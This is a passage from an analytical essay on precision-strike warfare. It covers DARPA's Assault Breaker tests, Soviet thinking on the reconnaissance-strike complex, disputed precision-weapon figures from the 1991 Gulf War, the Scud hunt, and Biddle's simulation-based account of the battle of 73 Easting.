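DARPA hired at least two competing companies for each major part and tested the parts before combining them. The last series of tests was in late 1982 at the White Sands missile range in New Mexico. Several of these tests failed, but in the final one, five gliding submunitions each hit a different tank. The Skeets hit nothing in this series.

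The tests showed that the missile and one type of submunition could work, but the evidence for the full sequence was much weaker. In the final test, the five tanks were standing still and a ground radar replaced the radar aircraft. The test therefore did not include the problem the complex was meant to solve, which was hitting a column that had moved since the first measurement.

NATO nevertheless built a war plan around the idea. Under Follow-on Forces Attack, its forces would use conventional weapons to delay and destroy the later Soviet echelons on their way to the front. *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution* records that the final proposals went to NATO's Military Committee in October 1981, and Watts dates the committee's endorsement to 1986. The plan was meant to make NATO less likely to face a choice between losing a conventional war and using nuclear weapons early. It could guide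 members' purchases, but it did not mean they had a working complex.

### What Soviet officers expected

From 1978, Soviet military journals printed more articles than ever before on Western guided weapons, the sensors that found their targets and the automated command systems that connected the two. Soviet writers attributed the reconnaissance-strike complex to the United States, and the Soviet military dictionary listed it as a foreign term. A related term, the reconnaissance-fire complex, referred to the same arrangement with shorter-range weapons such as artillery, according to *The Likely Future Course of the Revolution in Military Affairs* (2010), a study for the Pentagon by the Washington think tank CSBA.

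Soviet officers expected the American programmes to change warfare more than most American commanders did. NATO and the US Army regarded deep strike mainly as a better way to stop the second echelon. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff from 1977 to 1984, thought it would completely change how armies fought. In the Soviet account, this was the third such revolution of the century. The first had come with tanks and aircraft, and the second with nuclear missiles.

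Nuclear deadlock made the new weapons especially important to Ogarkov. *Marshal Ogarkov and the New Revolution in Soviet Military Affairs* (FitzGerald, 1987) traces his published writings from the late 1970s onwards. He had come to believe that the victim of a nuclear attack would always have enough weapons left for a devastating reply, and that neither side could keep a nuclear war limited. A conventional weapon that could serve the same military purpose as a nuclear weapon was therefore more useful than another nuclear weapon. Other Soviet writers added that such a conventional weapon would not contaminate ground that their own troops had to cross.

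In the army newspaper *Red Star* on 9 May 1984, Ogarkov predicted that such weapons would increase the destructive power of conventional forces at least tenfold. Soviet theorists expected strikes to reach ten times deeper than on the Eastern Front in the Second World War. They also expected each precision weapon to have a 0.6 to 0.9 probability of destroying its target, fixed or moving.

These probabilities were forecasts, since neither side had a working complex from which to measure them. They are believable for a weapon that has already reached the right place, but they look far too high for the whole attack, because each of the five steps up to the hit would have to work 98 per cent of the time to give a combined probability of 0.9. American specialists later concluded that Soviet analysts of Assault Breaker's tests had given the US military far more credit than it deserved.

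Some American officials were happy to encourage this belief. In his foreword to Krepinevich's assessment, Andrew Marshall writes that the Office of Net Assessment noticed the Soviet anxiety and concluded that further American investment would usefully increase it.

The Soviet General Staff also looked for an answer. It revived a 1930s theory of attacking the enemy's whole depth at once, and it planned to send armoured groups into NATO's rear early, before NATO could destroy the Soviet forces following them. In the Zapad-83 exercise, Soviet troops practised fighting a war in which both sides had guided munitions and reconnaissance-strike complexes.

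### Why the Soviet Union could not build it

The Soviet Union was the first to understand the reconnaissance-strike complex, but it still fell behind. Its theorists had made the serious mistake of assuming that both sides would acquire the new weapons and sensors at about the same rate, so the advantage would go to whichever side understood them first.

Computing was part of the reason. A coordination centre has to compare many reports and calculate a new aim point before the column moves on, which is very hard without fast, reliable computers. Watts cites a 1985 CIA study for his estimate that the Soviet Union was as much as a decade behind the United States in digital computing. In 1982 Ogarkov told an American journalist that Soviet technology was a generation or two behind and that some offices in his ministry had no computer.

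Ogarkov wrote in the mid-1980s that there were not yet enough of the new weapons to change how the army was organised. He had quarrelled with the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, over the invasion of Afghanistan and over which weapons to buy, and he lost his post in September 1984. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power the next year, wanted to repair the economy and would not pay for a military transformation.

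Historians disagree about how far the new technology caused Ogarkov's removal. *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution* says that his proposed reforms had no support in the Kremlin. FitzGerald found no sign that Soviet officers disagreed about the need for the new weapons, and rejects the popular story that Ogarkov lost his job for demanding them. Both may be right, because officers could agree on the weapons while politicians refused to pay for them. FitzGerald also relied heavily on published Soviet writing, where a dispute over budgets was unlikely to appear.

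The war in Afghanistan showed how far Soviet practice was behind theory. Commanders had reconnaissance, command posts and firepower, but could connect them only in a few local operations. The theory also suited the enemy poorly, because it dealt with large armoured forces, not guerrillas.

### How the idea returned to Washington

Marshall's office had followed the Soviet writing since the late 1970s, but the main American debate began only after the Cold War had started to wind down. In December 1990, as American troops gathered in the Gulf, Marshall asked Krepinevich to think about how military competition might change. They met again on 24 January 1991, a week into the air campaign, and discussed how they would recognise a new blitzkrieg. Formal work on the assessment started that August, and it circulated in July 1992.

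Krepinevich accepted the Soviet view that a "military-technical revolution" was under way and thought it might increase military capabilities tenfold or more. A longer version of the assessment followed in 1993. The name later became "revolution in military affairs" because too many readers had taken "military-technical" to mean that technology alone was enough.

Krepinevich saw the Gulf War as an early glimpse of the revolution rather than its completion. He compared it with the Battle of Cambrai in 1917, which gave an early indication of what massed tanks could do, and thought the United States in 1992 might be at the stage armies had reached with tanks in the early 1920s. The coalition had needed nearly six months before the war to connect its systems, and even then it achieved "only a fraction of their combat potential".

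By 1995 Marshall was telling the Senate that long-range precision weapons, joined to good sensors and command systems, would come to dominate much of warfare over the next 20 to 50 years. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Signs of a Revolution* (1995) agreed that something important was happening, but objected that a change lasting fifty years was hardly a revolution and that some of the people predicting it exaggerated. It also reported a prediction by researchers at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, that weapons of the 2030s would be about as intelligent as chickens.

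### Why joining the parts was so hard

Krepinevich thought the next breakthrough would come from connecting the network of weapons to the networks that find targets and assess damage. In the 1993 version he predicted this would be the hardest part of the change. Twenty years later Watts thought Krepinevich had been right, and used the difficulty to explain why other countries had been so slow to copy the United States.

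*Assault Breaker*, DARPA's short account of the programme, presents it as the foundation for several successful systems, including the JSTARS radar aircraft and the Army's ATACMS missile. But these systems did not together form the complex that DARPA had tested. The first ATACMS carried bomblets for soft targets such as supply sites, and the Army cancelled the version with tank-hunting submunitions in 2003. Two decades after the tests at White Sands, JSTARS still could not send course corrections to a missile in flight.

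Much of the difficulty was organisational. The complex would have made the Army depend on Air Force aircraft to find targets for its missiles, and the Air Force would have had to support those missiles although it preferred to attack the same targets with its own aircraft. Both services also had other things to buy, including new tanks and fighters. They could not agree on what information the coordination centre should receive, so Perry let each develop its own version.

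Each machine in the complex was narrow and of little use by itself against a distant column. The radar could only locate the column, and the missile needed that location to hit it. The large gain came from passing information between the machines quickly enough to strike the column, and people had to design those connections and persuade rival organisations to use them.

For the same reason, improving one part may achieve less than its designers expect. Suppose that matching the sensor reports takes five of the ten minutes, and approval, launch and flight take the other five. AI targeting software that cut the matching to a few seconds would halve the delay, but the column would still have moved about 2.5 kilometres by the time the weapon arrived.

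## What precision weapons did in the 1991 Gulf War

Just over eight years after the last Assault Breaker test, American forces used much of this technology in a war against Iraq. The war lasted 43 days, from 17 January to 28 February 1991, and the main ground offensive took up only the final 100 hours. American aircraft flew about 40,000 sorties, or individual flights, against ground targets and another 50,000 in support, according to *Operation Desert Storm* (1996), an evaluation by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. The support sorties included refuelling, radar jamming and fighter patrols.

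### Getting past the air defences

American aircraft had to get close to their targets to use laser-guided bombs, so they attacked Iraq's air defences first. Iraqi radar posts reported to a chain of operations centres, which directed missile batteries and fighters. From Balloons to Drones' *Looking Back at Iraqi Air Defences during Operation DESERT STORM* says the network's designers never meant it to face an air attack as large as the one in 1991. Iraq also had about 8,000 anti-aircraft guns, which reportedly operated independently of the network.

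The F-117 got past the radars because its shape deflects most of the radar energy away from the receiver. It flew only at night, when gunners could not see it either. The Air Force argued that being hard to detect also made its bombing more accurate. An F-117 pilot could fly steadily and keep the laser on the target after releasing a bomb, whereas the crew of an ordinary bomber often has to swerve to avoid a missile and may lose the laser's aim.

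Ordinary bombers needed other aircraft to suppress Iraqi air defences. Some jammed the radars, and others fired missiles that homed in on radar transmissions. Iraqi missile crews needed their radars to guide their missiles, but they risked losing a radar whenever they switched it on.

Lockheed, which built the F-117, claimed after the war that 30 of them had struck 37 important targets in the first 24 hours and "collapsed" Iraq's air defence system. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), a longer and largely declassified version of the evaluation, reports that Air Force records credited F-117s with hits on only 21 of the 37 targets, including nine of the 15 that belonged to the air defence system. American intelligence analysts assessed 11 of those 15 and found that eight still worked and needed another attack.

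On the same night, 167 other aircraft attacked radars and operations centres. Air Force intelligence described the network as "crippled" on the third day, though it was still passing information, and as "down but not out" on the fifth. The F-117 clearly helped, but the defences failed over several days under attack from many kinds of aircraft.

After the second day of the war, most bombers dropped their weapons from medium or high altitude to avoid anti-aircraft guns, so their sensors had a poorer view of the ground.

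### From Baghdad to the army in the field

Planners had scripted the first three days in detail. Besides the air defences, their targets included government and military headquarters, communications, power stations and weapons plants. The F-117s attacked the best-defended targets in Baghdad at night, and Tomahawk cruise missiles continued the attack by day.

The Pentagon reported a 98 per cent success rate for the Tomahawk, but this counted only successful launches. A later study by the Center for Naval Analyses and the Defense Intelligence Agency, cited by GAO, found that about as many missiles failed to reach their targets as hit them. The missile navigated by the height of the ground, so routes over flat desert were hard to plan. Two Tomahawks hit the air defence headquarters in Baghdad but made only small craters in its roof, 11 feet of reinforced concrete. The Navy fired 288 Tomahawks,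 none of them after 1 February.

On the third day, 72 F-16s attacked in and around Baghdad, and Iraq shot down two of them. Planners then assigned only F-117s and cruise missiles to the city centre, and the missile strikes later ended. Other bombers continued to attack the outskirts.

Most of the air effort was directed at the Iraqi army in and near Kuwait. Planners divided the area into squares called kill boxes and sent aircraft to find targets in each. Over the 38 days before the ground offensive, aircraft made about 37,500 strikes in these boxes. Iraqi units mostly stayed in place, often with their tanks in recognisable formations. F-111F crews hunted the tanks at night with infrared sights and laser-guided bombs. Sand cools faster than metal after sunset, so for several hours the tanks showed up as warmer than the ground around them.

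Nobody knows how many vehicles each kind of weapon destroyed. Analysts doubted pilots' claims and credited only one of every three tanks that pilots of the A-10 attack aircraft reported destroying.

Unguided bombs had a different use against the army. A tank unit can stop functioning with most of its tanks intact if its soldiers desert or are too frightened to fight. The U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), directed by the historian Eliot Cohen, describes how B-52s had this effect by dropping large numbers of cheap bombs. One prisoner, apparently a veteran of the war with Iran, called the bombing the worst thing he had experienced in combat. Others described their fear when they heard bombs falling on distant units. Prisoners are a biased sample because they had already given up, and the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, apparently held together to the end. Even so, hits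 per bomb is a poor measure of these raids, because much of their purpose was to break soldiers' will to fight.

### The F-117's hit rate

The F-117 flew 2 per cent of the campaign's sorties but struck 40 per cent of the strategic targets, according to Watts. This is the most quoted figure in its favour, though it partly reflects how planners assigned targets. By GAO's calculation, F-117s made up 32 per cent of the American aircraft that could drop laser-guided bombs built to penetrate hardened buildings. On the first day, planners gave them a similar share of the strategic targets, 35 per cent. The 40 per cent figure counts targets struck, several of which needed more than one attack.

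The Pentagon told Congress that F-117s had dropped 2,040 bombs and hit with 1,634 of them, a rate of 80 per cent. GAO put the rate at 41 to 60 per cent. Much of the difference comes from what each side counted.

The Pentagon counted only bombs that left the aircraft. GAO began with the 2,271 strikes that planners had scheduled. On 569 of these the pilot dropped nothing, in 412 cases because of the weather and in most of the others because of a fault in flight. Pilots therefore released bombs on 75 per cent of scheduled strikes. GAO multiplied this by the hit rate for bombs dropped, which it put between 55 and 80 per cent:

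0.75 × 0.55 ≈ 0.41

0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60

The lower estimate of 55 per cent excludes all the hits for which the evidence was weak, while the higher estimate includes them. The F-117 unit's records listed 1,677 hits. For 535 of them, almost a third, GAO found that the video was missing or inconclusive, or that something else in the records cast doubt on the hit.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. In peacetime training, the unit treated a miss of more than 3 feet as a gross error. During the war, it credited a hit if the bomb had probably harmed the enemy, even if the bomb had struck the bunker next to the intended one. Among the credited hits with a recorded miss distance, half had landed within 5 metres of the aim point, close enough to wreck many targets, but one had landed 164 metres away.

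In its comments on the draft, the Pentagon accepted that the 80 per cent figure was exaggerated, but argued that putting two out of every five delivered bombs on target was still a "quantum leap" in accuracy. This understated the weapon's accuracy, because two in five is the low estimate for scheduled strikes, whereas GAO's low estimate for delivered bombs is 55 per cent.

The hit rate for bombs dropped better measures how well the weapon steered. A planner deciding how many aircraft to send needs the rate for scheduled strikes, because the target survives whether the bomb misses or the pilot turns back.

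GAO also compared the F-117 with the F-111F, an older bomber without stealth, on 49 targets that both attacked. The F-111F hit the target on 85 per cent of its strikes and the F-117 on 80 per cent. But the F-111F dropped about two bombs per strike, while the F-117 usually dropped one, and the F-111F's records counted a strike as a success if at least one bomb hit. If the two bombs hit or miss independently, each needs only a 61 per cent chance of hitting to produce the 85 per cent rate. The comparison still shows that an aircraft without stealth could use guided bombs very effectively, at least after other aircraft had weakened the defences.

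### Cloud, smoke and humidity

The war coincided almost exactly with what the U.S. Air Force's survey calls one of the longest periods of sustained bad weather in the region's recent history. Pilots told GAO that cloud, rain, fog, smoke and even high humidity seriously degraded their infrared, television and laser equipment. From medium altitude they sometimes could not tell a tank from a truck, or a working tank from a destroyed one.

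Even bad weather in Iraq may be better than ordinary weather elsewhere. The cloud base over Baghdad has historically been at or below 3,000 feet only 9 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent at Osan in South Korea and 64 per cent at St Petersburg. With the same equipment, F-117 pilots would probably have turned back more often in a European war.

Some aircraft could use radar to bomb through cloud, but only with unguided weapons. Planners learned to send F-117s when they expected clear skies and to give suitable targets to radar bombers when they did not.

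### How many bombs a target took

GAO also found that each destroyed target received, on average, 11 tons of guided munitions, the weight of eleven large laser-guided bombs, and 44 tons of unguided ones. These averages seem hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's 1993 finding that one ton of guided munitions replaced 12 to 20 tons of unguided ones for each target destroyed.

The Air Force's supporters immediately criticized the evaluation. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Launches a Dud* (1996) put the average at 2.2 guided weapons per target destroyed, and said planners had often ordered the second one only in case the first failed. It also said commanders saved guided weapons for the most difficult targets, which would make their results look worse.

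The magazine also quoted Paul Kaminski, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, who objected to how GAO had handled the damage reports. Suppose two guided bombs wreck a command post on Monday and F-16s drop twenty unguided bombs on the ruins on Tuesday. If nobody assesses the damage until Wednesday, GAO's calculation gives all twenty-two bombs the same weight.

Kaminski's objection is sound. GAO acknowledged that the damage reports could not separate the effects of different weapons on the same target. The figures of 11 and 44 tons therefore cover everything the coalition dropped on the targets it destroyed. They can be correct alongside the ratio of 1 ton to 12–20 tons, which compares how much of each kind of munition it took to destroy a target.

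The word "target" also covered very different things. In GAO's data, one target could be a whole airfield or a large factory complex, and 37 of the targets attacked with Tomahawks together contained 173 aim points. Eleven tons may therefore mean only one or two bombs on each of several buildings. The magazine does not define the term, but 2.2 weapons would be a plausible average for a single building or bridge.

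GAO had stronger evidence against another claim, "one target, one bomb", which the bomb-maker Texas Instruments used in its advertising. GAO chose 20 targets with a single aim point each, including bunkers, bridges and aircraft shelters, and counted how many of the most advanced laser-guided bombs were dropped on each. Every target received at least two, and the average was four.

The Pentagon replied that such targets often need more than one bomb even after a direct hit, and GAO agreed. In other cases crews attacked again because nobody had told them the target was already destroyed. At Tallil airfield at least seven bombs hit one bunker, although the third and fourth had done the required damage. The average of four is therefore a poor guide to accuracy, but it shows how many bombs and flights commanders used.

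Even so, Watts reports that the 1993 panel estimated that each ton of guided munitions saved 35 to 40 tons of aircraft fuel as well as the unguided bombs it replaced. But guided weapons made up 84 per cent of the total cost of munitions in 1991 and only about 8 per cent of the tonnage delivered.

### From 8 per cent to over 60

GAO concluded that the armed forces' growing reliance on guided munitions "may not be appropriate" and advised the Pentagon to reconsider its mix of guided and unguided weapons, but the services kept buying guided ones. The United States had 229 aircraft in the 1991 war that could deliver laser-guided weapons. By 1996 the Air Force alone expected to have about 500. The new purchases included satellite-guided bombs, which solved the problem GAO had found with using guided weapons in cloud.

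Guided weapons made up less than 8 per cent of munitions by number in 1991. Their share grew in the air campaigns against Serbia in 1999 and in Afghanistan in 2001 and 2002, and passed 60 per cent in Iraq in 2003. These counts leave out missiles fired from helicopters. Including the about 3,050 Hellfire missiles that helicopters fired in 1991 would raise that year's share to about 9 per cent.

The share of guided weapons rose much more than their number. Watts gives more than 210,000 unguided munitions for 1991 and fewer than 10,000 for 2003. Together with the percentages, these totals imply very roughly 15,000 to 20,000 guided weapons in each campaign. The main change was that American aircraft almost stopped dropping unguided weapons. This shows that commanders had come to trust guided weapons for routine strikes, which they had not done in 1991. Guidance was not the only reason for the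 fall, however, because the 2003 air campaign was also shorter and had different aims.

The shift to precision weapons came later on the ground. In 1991 the US Army's multiple-rocket launchers fired more than 9,600 unguided rockets, each carrying over 600 small grenades, but only about 30 of the longer-range ATACMS missiles.

### The hunt for mobile Scuds

Iraq's Scud missiles had little military value. The modified version that Iraq fired at Israel and Saudi Arabia had a CEP of 1,500 to 2,000 metres, so it could be aimed at a city but not at a particular building. The danger was mainly political, because the coalition included several Arab states and might split if Israel retaliated. Commanders therefore made hunting the launchers a high priority.

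Mobile launchers could hide under a bridge, drive to a firing site, launch and leave within minutes. To destroy one, the coalition had to detect the launch, find the vehicle that had fired and hit it before it disappeared. Hitting it was the easiest step, because the launchers had no armour and ordinary bombs could destroy them.

Early-warning satellites detected all 88 Scud launches from the heat of the rocket motors, but identified only the general area. Ten minutes after a launch, a launcher driving at 50 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within nearly 220 square kilometres.

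Planners soon noticed that Iraq always fired at close to the missile's maximum range, just over 600 kilometres. Since they knew which cities the missiles were reaching, they could work out roughly where the launchers were. They marked out search areas called "Scud boxes" in western and southeastern Iraq and kept aircraft over them. At night F-15Es searched the western box, while F-16s searched the eastern one and worked with the JSTARS radar aircraft. By day A-10 pilots flew along the roads in pairs and looked for launchers through binoculars.

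The effort used about a quarter of the F-15Es and a quarter of the F-16s equipped for night attack. General Merrill McPeak, the Air Force's chief of staff, said it had used three times the resources he had expected. Time's *Iraq* counts 2,493 missions.

When crews hunting Scud launchers saw a missile rise in the dark, they managed to target its launcher less than 20 per cent of the time, according to The National Interest's *What the Great Scud Hunt Tells About a War With North Korea*. Infrared sights could not distinguish a launcher from an ordinary truck, and crews also mistook herds of goats for launchers. They aimed about half the weapons released in the hunt at places where a launcher might be hiding, such as road bridges.

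The Iraqis also made the search harder. They used decoys, and they sent orders by buried cable, which left the coalition few radio signals to intercept. They fired 71 of the 88 missiles in darkness.

Aircrews reported striking about 100 mobile launchers. During the war, the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Iraq had only 36, although that was probably too low. The Department of Defense's *Scud Oxidizer Incidents* repeats the survey's later finding that most, and possibly all, of the 100 were decoys, other vehicles or objects that looked like Scuds to the sensors.

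The result became a matter of public dispute in 1992, when the writer Mark Crispin Miller asserted that the raids had destroyed no mobile launchers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three* traces his case partly to William Ritter, a Marine reserve captain who had analysed Scuds at the American headquarters in Riyadh. The U.S. Air Force's survey team thought that neither a claim of no kills nor the crews' claims of success could be proved, but concluded that air attacks had probably destroyed few launchers.

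The team also argued that the patrols had made it harder for Iraq to fire. In 1988, near the end of its war with Iran, Iraq had bombarded Iranian cities with Scuds while nobody hunted the launchers. Its weekly launch rate in 1991 was 34 per cent lower, even though it probably had about 30 per cent more missiles. If launches had risen in proportion to its stock of missiles, Iraq would have fired about twice as many. It also fired 40 of its first 42 missiles in salvos, but 27 of its last 39 singly, which suggests its crews were finding it harder to coordinate.

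The estimate that the hunt halved the number of launches is shaky, because it assumes that Iraq wanted to fire as often as it had in 1988. In both wars the rate fell after the first two weeks and later recovered, which could mean that crews had used up the missiles stored near the firing sites. Better evidence that the hunt had an effect is that Iraqi crews avoided launching in daylight, probably because they feared that pilots would see them. Still, Iraq kept firing until the end of the war, and Scuds killed 28 American soldiers.

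### Was it a reconnaissance-strike complex?

Soviet analysts thought the coalition had joined reconnaissance, communications, control and strikes into one system for the first time. Watts, who had led the survey's work on operations and their effects, was more cautious because the parts did not yet work together well enough to hit fleeting targets.

Most of the campaign's successes support his view, because headquarters, bridges and most Iraqi tanks stayed in place, so crews could hit them without a complex of this kind. The Scud launchers were the clearest test of whether the coalition could do more, and the coalition mostly failed it.

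But poor integration explains only part of that failure. The U.S. Air Force's survey team considered the coalition's wartime linking of satellites, command posts and patrolling aircraft into a working network a remarkable achievement, and noted that warning times improved as the hunt went on. The network could bring a crew to roughly the right place, but the crew's sensors often could not pick out the launcher. A faster link would have reduced the area to search, but crews would still have had trouble telling a launcher from a truck.

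Watts's judgement is therefore right about the force as a whole, but the sensors also had to improve. Telling a launcher from a truck or a decoy is a bounded recognition task, so it suits narrow AI. In 1991 pilots had to do it while flying at 12,000 to 15,000 feet, usually at night.

American special operations forces did later learn to find and strike fleeting targets in near-real time, while hunting individual al-Qaeda and Taliban leaders in the long wars after 2001.

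## How much of the 1991 result came from technology

The bombing missed most of the Scud launchers, but the coalition lost very few troops in the ground offensive that followed. Biddle counts 240 coalition deaths in the whole war, fewer than one for every 3,000 troops. Israel's loss rate was more than ten times as high in the Six-Day War of 1967, a famously one-sided victory, and Germany's was more than twenty times as high in its invasions of Poland and France.

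Analysts had tried hard to predict the coalition's casualties, often by analogy with earlier wars in the Middle East. The best published forecast was too high by a factor of three and the next best by a factor of six. Most were too high by a factor of more than ten, and some official projections were reportedly too high by a factor of more than 200.

Few people were surprised that the coalition won the Gulf War in 1991, but its low losses were unexpected, and they persuaded many people that a revolution in warfare had begun. Whether narrow AI could produce a similar result depends on what caused those low losses.

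### The weapons or the enemy

Those who credit technology can point to both the air war and the ground war. By the time the ground offensive began on 24 February, bombing had destroyed about 48 per cent of the Iraqi tanks in and near Kuwait and almost 60 per cent of the artillery. The American M1A1 tank had a thermal (infrared) sight and a gun that could destroy an Iraqi tank with its first shot from 3,000 metres.

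The Battle of 73 Easting shows what these advantages could do. On the afternoon of 26 February, part of the US 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment drove through a sandstorm into a brigade of the Republican Guard. One American troop, with nine M1 tanks and twelve lighter Bradley vehicles, hit 37 Iraqi tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. In the whole battle the Americans destroyed 113 armoured vehicles. Iraqi fire destroyed one Bradley and killed one American.

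The rival explanation is that the Iraqi army was too weak to put up a fight. The political scientist John Mueller, whom Biddle quotes, wrote that "the Americans gave a war and no one showed up". During the war, American commanders estimated that Iraq had 547,000 troops in the area, but the U.S. Air Force's survey later put the number at 200,000 to 220,000 on the eve of the ground offensive. Conscripts near the border surrendered in large numbers.

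Iraq also gave the coalition six months to prepare without interference. Rochlin and Demchak (1991), in *Lessons of the Gulf War*, argue that the advanced weapons worked because the organisations behind them had this time. Some helicopter pilots wearing night-vision goggles crashed while flying low over the flat desert, so pilots stopped flying low at night until they had practised new procedures. The Army took parts and mechanics from its units in Germany and the United States, and its M1 tanks reportedly reached 90 per cent reliability, though three years earlier it had struggled to diagnose faults in the M1s it kept in Europe. Rochlin and Demchak think the United States would probably have won even with fewer and simpler weapons.

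Older wars also suggest that good soldiers can matter more than good equipment. In *Technology and the Human Factor in War*, Dupuy (1997) compared the results of battles with those he would expect from each side's numbers, weapons and positions, and treated the difference as a measure of troop quality. For one German attack during the Battle of Kursk in 1943, he calculated that 100 German soldiers were worth 240 Soviet soldiers with comparable equipment. The ratio is less precise than it looks, because any error in how his formula rates a weapon also affects the measure of troop quality.

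Dupuy also reports a conversation from 1982, after Israel had defeated Syrian forces in Lebanon. An American general asked Rafael Eytan, the Israeli chief of staff, whether the victory proved that American weapons were better than Soviet ones. Eytan replied that the result would have been the same if the two armies had swapped weapons.

### Why Biddle rejects both explanations

Biddle thinks each explanation leaves out too much. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks and 2,100 other armoured vehicles survived the bombing, and the Republican Guard had lost less than 24 per cent of its tanks. Many crews then surrendered, but he counts at least 600 tanks and 600 other armoured vehicles in divisions that resisted. At 73 Easting, some Iraqi infantry hid until the Americans had driven past and then fired rockets at them from behind, and Iraqi units counterattacked after dark.

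In 1967, Arab armies with 2,250 tanks destroyed about 300 Israeli tanks, or 13 for every 100 of their own. At that rate, 1,200 Iraqi vehicles would have destroyed about 160 coalition vehicles, but the actual number was about 40. Biddle acknowledges that the comparison is crude. It suggests that the bombing and surrenders partly explain the low losses, because they left far fewer Iraqis fighting, but that those who fought were only about a quarter as effective as the Arab armies of 1967.

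The M1A1 can't account for this either. Most Marine tanks were M60A1s, a 1960s model that lacked the M1A1's thermal sights, gun and armour, yet the Marines lost a smaller share of their tanks than the Army did.

At the National Training Center in California's Mojave Desert, American units with M1A1s fight mock battles against a resident force that simulates Soviet-made T-72 tanks, the type the Republican Guard used. The resident force almost always wins. Biddle cites John Nagl, then an Army lieutenant, who described a tank unit that won in Iraq and later lost in the Mojave. The resident force has the advantage of familiar ground, but its record is hard to reconcile with the idea that the M1A1 makes crews almost safe.

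Superior numbers don't explain the result any better. At Medina Ridge, a Republican Guard brigade defended prepared positions against an American brigade of about the same size. The Iraqi brigade lost its armour in 40 minutes and killed no Americans.

That leaves poor Iraqi skill, which Biddle accepts as a cause but not as the only one. Israel in 1967 and Britain in the Falklands in 1982 also had much better soldiers than their opponents, and both had loss rates at least ten times the coalition's. This argument is weaker than the others because nobody has a good way to measure differences in skill between armies, so the gap in 1991 could have been unusually wide.

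### Mistakes that the weapons could exploit

Biddle himself attributes the result to technology and skill multiplying each other's effects. Armies had always suffered for their mistakes, but the coalition's weapons made the same mistakes much more damaging. He focuses mainly on two of these mistakes.

Western tank crews dig their positions into the ground and hide the soil they remove, but the Republican Guard piled sand in front of its vehicles. The Americans could see these mounds from thousands of metres away on the flat desert, so they knew where to shoot. The sand also gave no protection. American crews saw rounds pass through it, through the vehicle behind it and out the other side. Enough solid earth would have stopped the same rounds, and thermal sights cannot detect a tank that is below ground level.

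The Iraqis' other mistake was failing to give warning. Armies post small groups ahead of their main position to report an attack. A one-word radio message is enough, and commanders can also agree to treat a missed check-in as a warning. At 73 Easting the forward posts apparently sent nothing before the Americans destroyed them, and the Iraqi commander did not react to their silence.

Bombing made this second mistake much worse. Iraqi crews had learned that pilots aimed at vehicles, so the crews spent less time in theirs and ran to shelters when they heard explosions. When American tanks opened fire without warning, many crews seem to have thought it was another air raid. In one part of the battlefield, 18 minutes passed before the Americans saw any return fire.

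The same effect helps explain why the Marines succeeded with older tanks. The Marine Corps estimated that most of the Iraqi armoured vehicles destroyed on its front were empty. Some crews had deserted, but others were caught outside their vehicles. Air power therefore saved coalition lives in a way that a count of bombed tanks does not measure.

The Americans also had to be skilled enough to use these openings. At 73 Easting they hit with 85 per cent of their shots at ranges of up to 2,000 metres, and they had kept a tight formation during a long drive through the sandstorm.

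### Fighting 73 Easting again

After the war, the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon, worked with DARPA and the Army to reconstruct the battle. Researchers surveyed the ground, interviewed participants and produced a minute-by-minute record of each vehicle. Analysts could then change the conditions and rerun the battle in Janus, an Army computer simulation in which the outcome of each shot depends partly on chance.

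Biddle used a set of these runs to test his explanation.

| Change from the real battle | Iraqi mistakes that remain | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | Poor positions and no warning | 2 |
| Iraqis dug in properly and warned | Neither | Almost 50 |
| Iraqis dug in properly | No warning | 5 |
| Iraqis warned | Poor positions | About 2 |
| Iraqis warned, US without thermal sights | Poor positions | 39 |
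| US without thermal sights | Both | 16 |
| US without thermal sights or air supremacy | Both | 40 |
| US formation strung out | Both | More than 25 |

When the Iraqis make neither mistake, the Americans lose more than 70 per cent of their vehicles despite having the same weapons and skill as in the real battle. Iraqi losses fall from 86 vehicles to about 30. Each Iraqi tank now waits below ground while its commander looks out of the hatch, and it drives up a ramp to fire only when he sees a target. He can't see far in the sandstorm, so the tank stays hidden until the Americans are close. Thermal sights could have given the Americans an advantage of more than 1,600 metres, but the Iraqi tanks are still below ground at that distance.

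If the Americans keep all their technology, correcting only one mistake barely helps the Iraqis. The Americans lose three more vehicles if the Iraqis have better positions, and almost no more if the Iraqis instead get a timely warning. Correcting both mistakes raises American losses by about 48 vehicles, compared with about three if the separate effects added up. Either mistake is enough for the Americans to win with their weapons. They can use thermal sights to destroy exposed tanks whose crews are ready, and surprise lets them destroy well-hidden tanks whose crews are elsewhere.

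Technology matters just as much in these runs. Without thermal sights and air supremacy, the Americans lose 38 more vehicles, even though the Iraqis still make both mistakes. Because taking away either technology or skill removes most of the advantage, nobody can attribute, for example, 60 per cent of the result to technology and 40 per cent to skill.

In the last run, the Americans attack less skilfully, in small groups that arrive one after another over a depth of about 30 kilometres. Each group can destroy some Iraqi tanks from a distance, but too few to stop the rest from firing back when the group comes closer.

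Biddle concludes that new technology greatly increases what a skilled army can do to an unskilled one, but changes wars between equally skilled armies much less.

### How far to trust the simulation

Janus gave both sides American-quality crews except where the analysts deliberately added a mistake, so the simulated Iraqis shot much better than the real ones. The run with almost 50 American losses shows what soldiers close to American standards might have done with Iraqi equipment. Iraq could not have inflicted those losses just by digging better fighting positions and answering its radios.

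The largest loss figure also depends on the ramps. In the Army's own runs, the better-prepared Iraqi tanks still had their turrets above ground throughout, and the results were much closer to those from runs where the Iraqis corrected only one mistake.

The simulation also kept vehicles on their historical routes in every run, apart from the delays in the strung-out attack. The simulated Americans therefore kept advancing even when the defence was destroying them, whereas a real commander might have stopped and called for artillery. H. R. McMaster, who led the troop of nine tanks, told Biddle that his plan would have been the same under the changed conditions, but he might still have departed from it after losing half his vehicles.

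### The air-power historians and other critics

Three replies to Biddle appeared in the journal *International Security* in 1997. Biddle (1997), in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, answered them point by point.

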